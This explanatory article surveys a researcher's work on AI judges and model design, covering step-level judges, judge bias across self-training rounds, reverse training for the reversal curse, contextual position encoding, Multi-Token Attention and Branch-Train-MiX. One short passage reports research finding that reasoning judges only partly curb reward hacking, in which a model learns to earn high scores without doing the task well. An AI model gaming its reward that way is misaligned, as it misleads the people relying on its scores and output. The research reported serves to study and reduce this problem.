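| Classifier trained on the same labels | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| StepWiser | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| StepWiser without written analysis | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| StepWiser without balanced labels | Not reported | 47.9 |

Writing an analysis first helped the larger model far more than the smaller one, probably because the larger one reasons better. Good chunks outnumbered bad ones, so without equal numbers of each in training, the judge learned to approve most steps and lost much of its ability to find errors. The best version, which used the third labeling rule, scored 61.9, compared with 43.9 for RL-TANGO, a judge of the same size that had learned only from whether final answers were correct.

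Better judging also improved problem solving, but by a smaller margin. The team had the 7B model write one chunk at a time and retry any chunk that StepWiser rejected, up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of math problems rose from 57.4% to 63.3% with StepWiser, compared with 61.5% with the best classifier. When the team used StepWiser to choose solutions for fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0%.

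Producing the labels for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight high-end graphics processors. The labels measure whether a step leads to the right answer rather than whether it is valid, so a faulty step can get a good label if the model usually recovers from it. The method also works only where a program can check the final answer.

### Judging during training and after answering

Golovneva's most recent work on judges appears to be *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), first released in January and revised that November. The paper brought judges into pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of raw text. Golovneva is the last of its 14 authors, a position that often goes to a senior member of the project.

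In the main experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 continuations of each passage, and a judge model scored them to determine which ones training should favor. When the judge scored safety, the model's average on safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1. When it scored factual accuracy, the average on factual tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged factual accuracy during training and also graded several of the factual tests, which could have inflated the factual result. The safety result is less likely to be inflated this way because a different model, a fine-tuned Llama, was the judge during safety training.

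The team also taught models to judge their own answers by writing a short assessment and a verdict after each one, a method they called post-thinking. This training raised the small model's average safety score from 91.1 to 94.6 even when the verdicts went unused. Using the verdicts to choose among eight continuations raised it to 98.2, close to the 99.4 reached when GPT-OSS-120B chose.

As with StepWiser, the team had to balance the labels. As the model became safer, it produced fewer unsafe examples to learn from and began to answer "Safe" more often. On a test set that was half unsafe, it flagged fewer than 10% of the examples. After the team restricted this part of the training to pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation, the model's verdicts were about 86% accurate.

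For math, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model and rewarded it when its verdicts matched those of a program that checked the answers. On the MATH-500 problems, single answers were right 52.3% of the time, and using the model's own verdicts to choose the best of eight raised accuracy to 60.9%. A vote for the most common answer did better, at 63.1%, and weighting that vote by the verdicts gave 65.3%.

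The model's verdicts were less reliable as a safeguard. It accepted 95.5% of its correct solutions to grade-school problems but caught only 45.3% of the wrong ones. It caught 80.6% of its wrong solutions to olympiad-level problems. Its verdicts on graduate-level science questions, which were outside its training, were about as good as chance.

### The risk of reinforcing bias

In Self-Taught Evaluators, a model's judgments help train the next judge, so a bias in the first could grow with each round. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, lists this among the method's potential problems.

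The risk depends largely on where the labels come from. In Self-Taught Evaluators, how the team built each pair of answers determines the right verdict, so the judge can't turn its own wrong verdicts into training data. The results show little sign of runaway bias, but also little progress on judges' known tendency to change their verdict when the two answers swap places. On HelpSteer2, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0% over five rounds. When a verdict had to be right in both orders to count, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%, so the gap between the two measures grew slightly.

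Meta-Rewarding has no such outside check on its assessments, and its biases grew quickly. The meta-judge chose the assessment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% by the second. When two assessments gave the same score, its rate of choosing the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. The judge's average score also rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues had tried to correct for position bias, but reported that it persisted and held back further improvement in the third round.

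A model can also repeat a mistake when it checks its own work. Tan and colleagues found that post-thinking was most reliable when the model tested an answer, for instance by substituting it back into the equation. When the model solved the problem again instead, it could repeat its faulty reasoning and approve the same wrong answer.

Later research suggests that a judge's preferences carry over to the models trained with it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after training with different judges. When a model from another family replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o as its judge fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, and that of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.9% to 30.8%. The score of a model trained with a combination of judges fell only from 36.4% to 35.5%.

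Researchers at Meta Superintelligence Labs and Yale studied whether judge models that reason before giving a verdict are harder to exploit. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, they found that such judges can reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task well.

Some of the specific biases may be fixable. *J4R* (2026) introduces a reinforcement learning method that trains judges to resist the effect of answer order, and its 7-billion-parameter judge outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7%. *J1* (Whitehouse et al., 2026), whose authors include Wang and Weston but not Golovneva, uses reinforcement learning to train judges on synthetic data alone. Its 32-billion-parameter judge beat OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks.

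## Changing how language models read and learn text

Golovneva's work on the design and training of language models began before the papers on judges and continued alongside them. Two papers on training came out in March 2024, one on how models keep track of position in May 2024, and one on attention in April 2025. Golovneva was first author of three of the four, and Weston and Sukhbaatar co-wrote them all.

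### Reverse Training

A language model that has learned "A is B" often fails when asked about B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, later one of Golovneva's co-authors, reported it independently at about the same time. In March 2024, GPT-4 could give the line of the US national anthem that follows "our flag was still there", but gave the wrong line when asked what comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave".

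The likely cause is that models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. The sentence "Ada Lovelace was the daughter of Lord Byron" trains a model to write "Lord Byron" after "Ada Lovelace", but not the other way around. Well-known facts appear online in both orders, but many others appear only once, so collecting more text does not solve the problem.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the training text but not the model. The model trains on every text twice, once as written and once reversed, and always predicts from left to right. The team compared four ways of reversing a text, and the table shows each one applied to a sample sentence.

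| Kind of reversal | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Ada Lovelace was the daughter of Lord Byron |
| Token | Byron Lord of daughter the was lace Love Ada |
| Word | Byron Lord of daughter the was Lovelace Ada |
| Entity-preserving | Lord Byron of daughter the was Ada Lovelace |
| Random segment | Lord Byron / daughter of / the / Ada Lovelace was |

Token reversal also reverses the order of the pieces that a model splits long words into, here "Love" and "lace". Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate program to find names and keeps the words within each name in their original order. Random segment reversal cuts the text into chunks of random length, up to a chosen maximum, and puts a marker between them (a slash in the table). The cuts change each time the model trains on the text.

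The first test used 10,000 pairs of made-up names. A small model was trained on every pair in one order and half of them in the other, and then had to reverse the rest. Standard training scored 0%. Word reversal scored 95.8% when names had two words but 2.0% when they had five, probably because the model had learned the names backwards and could not put them back in normal order. Entity-preserving reversal and reversal of random segments of up to five words both scored 100% at every name length. When the random segments were limited to two words, the score on five-word names was 22.7%.

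A second test used biographies of 100,000 invented people. Given all of a person's details, a model with standard training never produced the full name, while models trained with entity-preserving reversal and random segment reversal reached 99.0% and 99.8% accuracy. Given only a birth date, every method scored about zero. In the reversed biographies the name came after the other details, so the models seem to have linked the name to those details as a group.

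Results on real people were much weaker. The team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name a celebrity when given the name of the celebrity's parent. With ten tries per question, the standard model got 3.9% right and the best reverse-trained model got 10.4%. The reverse-trained model used word reversal for 95% of its reversed text and entity-preserving reversal for only 5%, because finding names took a lot of computation.

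Reversal worked better for teaching a model new facts. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on statements about fictitious celebrities, then tested it on the same facts in the opposite order.

| Fine-tuning method | Learned name first, asked for name | Learned description first, asked for description |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 89.7% | 6.0% |
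| Random segment reversal | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Entity-preserving reversal keeps names intact but scrambles descriptions, which explains the low figure in its last column.

When the team pretrained a model with reversal but then used standard fine-tuning to teach it the fictitious facts, it again scored 0% at recovering names. The model apparently had to be trained on each new fact in reverse, so these results don't show that a model learns the general rule that "A is B" implies "B is A".

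Later research on other remedies supports the same conclusion. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words and have the model fill them in. They found that a model could reverse a fact only if training had made it predict the first-named entity. Its internal representations suggested that it stored the two directions of the fact as separate entries.

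Reverse training doubles the computation each text requires, so with a fixed amount of computation the model can train on only half as much original text. On nine standard benchmarks, the random segment model averaged 48.8%, compared with 47.5% for a standard model trained on the same text and 49.4% for a standard model given the same amount of computation, and therefore twice the text. The method therefore makes most sense when text is scarcer than computing power.

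Researchers were still proposing other fixes in 2026. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) cites reverse training and offers a different one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) looks at models that do not write strictly from left to right. It lists reverse training among several earlier approaches, which suggests that researchers refer to the method but have not adopted it as the standard solution.

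### Attention and the problem of position

Golovneva's other two first-author papers from this period change attention itself. For each word, a model computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents what the word is looking for, the key what it offers to other words, and the value the information it passes on. (Strictly, each "word" here is a token.) To process word i, the model multiplies its query q with the key k of each word up to that point, which gives a score for each. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

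weight on word j = e^(q · k_j) / (e^(q · k_1) + … + e^(q · k_i))

The output is the average of the values, using these weights. A model has many attention "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own queries and keys.

This formula does not depend on word order, so developers add a position encoding, which usually indicates how many tokens back each word is. Sentences and paragraphs vary in length, so counting tokens is a poor way to find them. Golovneva and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B Chat two sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* and asked how many times "Alice" appeared in the last one. The correct answer was zero, but GPT-4 answered one and Llama answered two.

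This is hard because a head's preference for recent tokens can outweigh its preference for the right token. Suppose a head needs to find the most recent x in a sequence made up mostly of y's. It must score x higher than y by some amount Δ. It must also score each position at least δ higher than the one before it, or it might choose an older x. If the last x is i tokens back, the y at the current position gains at least i × δ over it from position alone, so the y gets more attention once i is greater than Δ/δ. With Δ = 2 and δ = 0.25, the head fails when the last x is more than eight tokens back.

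### Contextual Position Encoding

Contextual Position Encoding, or CoPE, lets the model choose what to count. Each head computes a gate between 0 and 1 for every earlier word:

g_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−q · k_j))

A gate near 1 means the word counts toward distance, and a gate near 0 means it doesn't. The position of word j, as seen from the current word i, is the sum of the gates from j to i:

p_j = g_j + g_(j+1) + … + g_i

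Suppose a head has learned to count full stops, and the model has just reached the last word of "Rain fell. Tom slept. He woke". With gates rounded to 0 or 1, the positions are:

| | Rain | fell | . | Tom | slept | . | He | woke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every word in the current sentence has position 0 and every word in the previous one has position 1, however long the sentences are. If all the gates were 1, the head would count tokens in the usual way.

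The model learns a list of numbers, e[p], for each whole-number position. Real gates produce fractions, so it blends the two nearest lists. For position 1.8, it uses 80% of e[2] and 20% of e[1]. It adds the result to the word's key before computing attention:

score for word j = q · (k_j + e[p_j])

The team first tested CoPE on artificial tasks likely to be hard for models with standard encodings. In Flip-Flop, a model must recall the last bit it was told to store while ignoring others. In selective copying, it repeats a sequence without the blanks. In counting, it tracks variables as a program resets and increases them. The table gives error rates. Its middle column shows results for the rotary method (RoPE), common in current models, on the first two tasks, and for a simpler relative encoding on counting.

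| Task | Absolute position | Rotary or relative position | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Flop, similar to training | 6.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Flip-Flop, longer gaps | 21.7% | 20.3% | 4.9% |
| Copying, similar to training | 16.9% | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Copying, more blanks | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting, one variable | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Counting, five variables | 71.5% | 22.4% | 7.4% |

The Flip-Flop result with longer gaps depended heavily on model size. When the team halved the model's internal dimension, CoPE's error rose to 33.2%, while the rotary method's fell to 8.9%.

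CoPE's gains on ordinary text were small. The team trained models of about 124 million parameters on Wikipedia and measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). CoPE scored 23.46, relative encoding scored 23.81, and the two combined scored 23.23. On computer code, a 20-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 3.9 with CoPE, compared with 4.1 with the rotary method. CoPE's advantage grew on texts much longer than those in training. Some attention heads also learned to focus on the current paragraph or section, as the team had hoped.

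CoPE adds fairly little computation because the gates reuse scores that attention already needs. Most of the extra computation depends on the number of positions, and 16 were enough for passages of 1,024 tokens. The bigger limitation is that the team did not test CoPE in models with billions of parameters or on the benchmarks that are standard for them. The team went back to the rotary method in its 2025 paper on attention.

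Other researchers have developed related ideas. *A Contextual-Aware Position Encoding for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) presents a method for systems that predict a user's next choice. It calculates positions from how dissimilar items are instead of how similar. *Context-aware Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) makes the rotary method depend on the text. After training on 512-token passages, its smaller model had a perplexity of 36.74 on 1,024-token passages, compared with 81.27 for the ordinary rotary method. This result supports the broader case for using context but does not test CoPE. *CoPE* (2026) describes an unrelated change to the rotary method, and its name is short for "Clipped RoPE".

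### Multi-Token Attention

In standard attention, each score comes from comparing one query with one key. In *Multi-Token Attention* (2025), Golovneva, Wang and colleagues argued that this makes it hard to find a passage by two features at once. To answer "Where did Alice see the rabbit?", a model must find a sentence that mentions both Alice and the rabbit. One head can find every "Alice" and another every "rabbit", but standard attention has no direct way to check where the two appear together.

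Multi-Token Attention (MTA) combines neighboring scores before turning them into weights. The scores form a grid, with a row for each query and a column for each key. MTA slides a small grid of learned numbers, called a kernel, over the scores and replaces each one with a weighted sum of those around it. This operation is a convolution:

new score (i, j) = sum over a and b of θ(a, b) × old score (i − a, j − b)

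Here θ(a, b) is a number in the kernel, a counts back over recent queries, and b covers keys on both sides of j. MTA masks words that come later in the text so the model can't use them.

In this simplified example, with invented scores, the kernel covers both query words and a whole short passage, and all its numbers are 1.

| Passage | Score for "Alice" | Score for "rabbit" | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
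| "Alice slept" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| "The rabbit ran" | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "Alice saw the rabbit" | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The first and third passages would tie on the "Alice" scores alone. After the convolution, the third scores 4 points higher than each of the others, so it gets about 55 times (e⁴) the weight of either.

MTA also mixes the weights of pairs of heads, so that one head's weights can strengthen or cancel the other's. Finally, it normalizes each head's output, a step borrowed from the earlier Differential Transformer.

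The team first tested models on finding the one block of random letters that contains two given letters. When models had to write out the whole five-letter block, the standard model's error averaged 51.6% and MTA's averaged 0.1%. But the standard model's results varied greatly between runs, and its error was only 1.3% when it had to give just the block's last letter. Standard attention can evidently learn to combine two clues, but not reliably.

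They then trained models with 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. To save computation, they applied the convolution over queries and keys in only a quarter of the layers, with a kernel that covered six queries and 11 keys. For the last two rows of the table, they trained the models further on longer passages and hid several facts, or "needles", in texts of about 4,000 tokens.

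| Test | Standard | Differential Transformer | MTA without normalization | MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 11.25 | 11.14 | 11.16 | 11.09 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 43.7% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA, which requires distant context | 17.6 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Retrieving two needles | 90.5% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| Retrieving six needles | 31.9% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 67.0% |

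MTA helped most with finding scattered information, as its design would predict, and made only a small difference on general benchmarks. Normalization improved the general results but hurt retrieval of six needles, so no version was best at everything. In one example of how the method works, a kernel strengthened attention wherever a sequence of words matched the current sequence, and it picked out the sentence with the requested fact.

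MTA's main drawback is speed. It adds only about 9,400 parameters, or 0.001%, but the team's implementation used 59.1 gigabytes of memory and processed 11,500 tokens per second, compared with 17.5 gigabytes and 54,300 tokens per second for a standard model. The standard model could train on nearly five times as much text in the same time, and the paper includes no test of whether MTA would still perform better. Much of the slowdown came from unoptimized code, because MTA couldn't use the standard model's fast attention software. Independent tests are hard to find, so most of the evidence for MTA still comes from the team itself.

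### Branch-Train-MiX

The fourth paper, *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to train a model in several subjects without having every processor constantly exchange updates. The researchers copied Llama-2 7B three times, trained the copies separately on math, code and Wikipedia, and then merged them with the original model. They averaged the attention layers, which they assumed were similar enough to combine this way. They kept the four sets of feedforward layers, which process each token separately, as distinct "experts". During a further 80 billion tokens of training, a small network called a router learned to choose two experts for each token.

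The merged model averaged 47.9% across several kinds of tasks, up from 40.7% for Llama-2 7B. It also avoided much of the specialists' forgetting, such as the code specialist's drop from 58.5% to 29.9% on a trivia test. But a simpler method, which started with four identical experts and trained them together, reached 47.3% with about 9% more computation. Training specialists separately therefore had a modest benefit at this scale. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried only three subjects and did not test the effect of instruction training on the merged model.

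### From architecture to training data

dblp's list, updated in December 2025, has no architecture paper by Golovneva after *Multi-Token Attention*. Her newer work on how models learn has concentrated on the text they learn from. She was third author of *Recycling the Web*, a June 2025 paper on improving the quality and quantity of pretraining data, and she shared equal credit with five of the other authors on *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* in 2026.

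Besides using judges during pretraining, Tan and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite parts of the training text. They split each document into an opening and a 128-token continuation. If the text was unsafe, the stronger model rewrote only the continuation. This let the new model learn to respond safely to an unsafe opening, which it could not have done if the team had deleted the whole document. Early in training, the new model learned mainly from original and rewritten continuations because its own were still poor. As the new model improved, the judge began to favor its continuations. In a later stage, called thinking mid-training, the team inserted written reasoning into ordinary text and rewarded the model for producing useful thoughts of its own.
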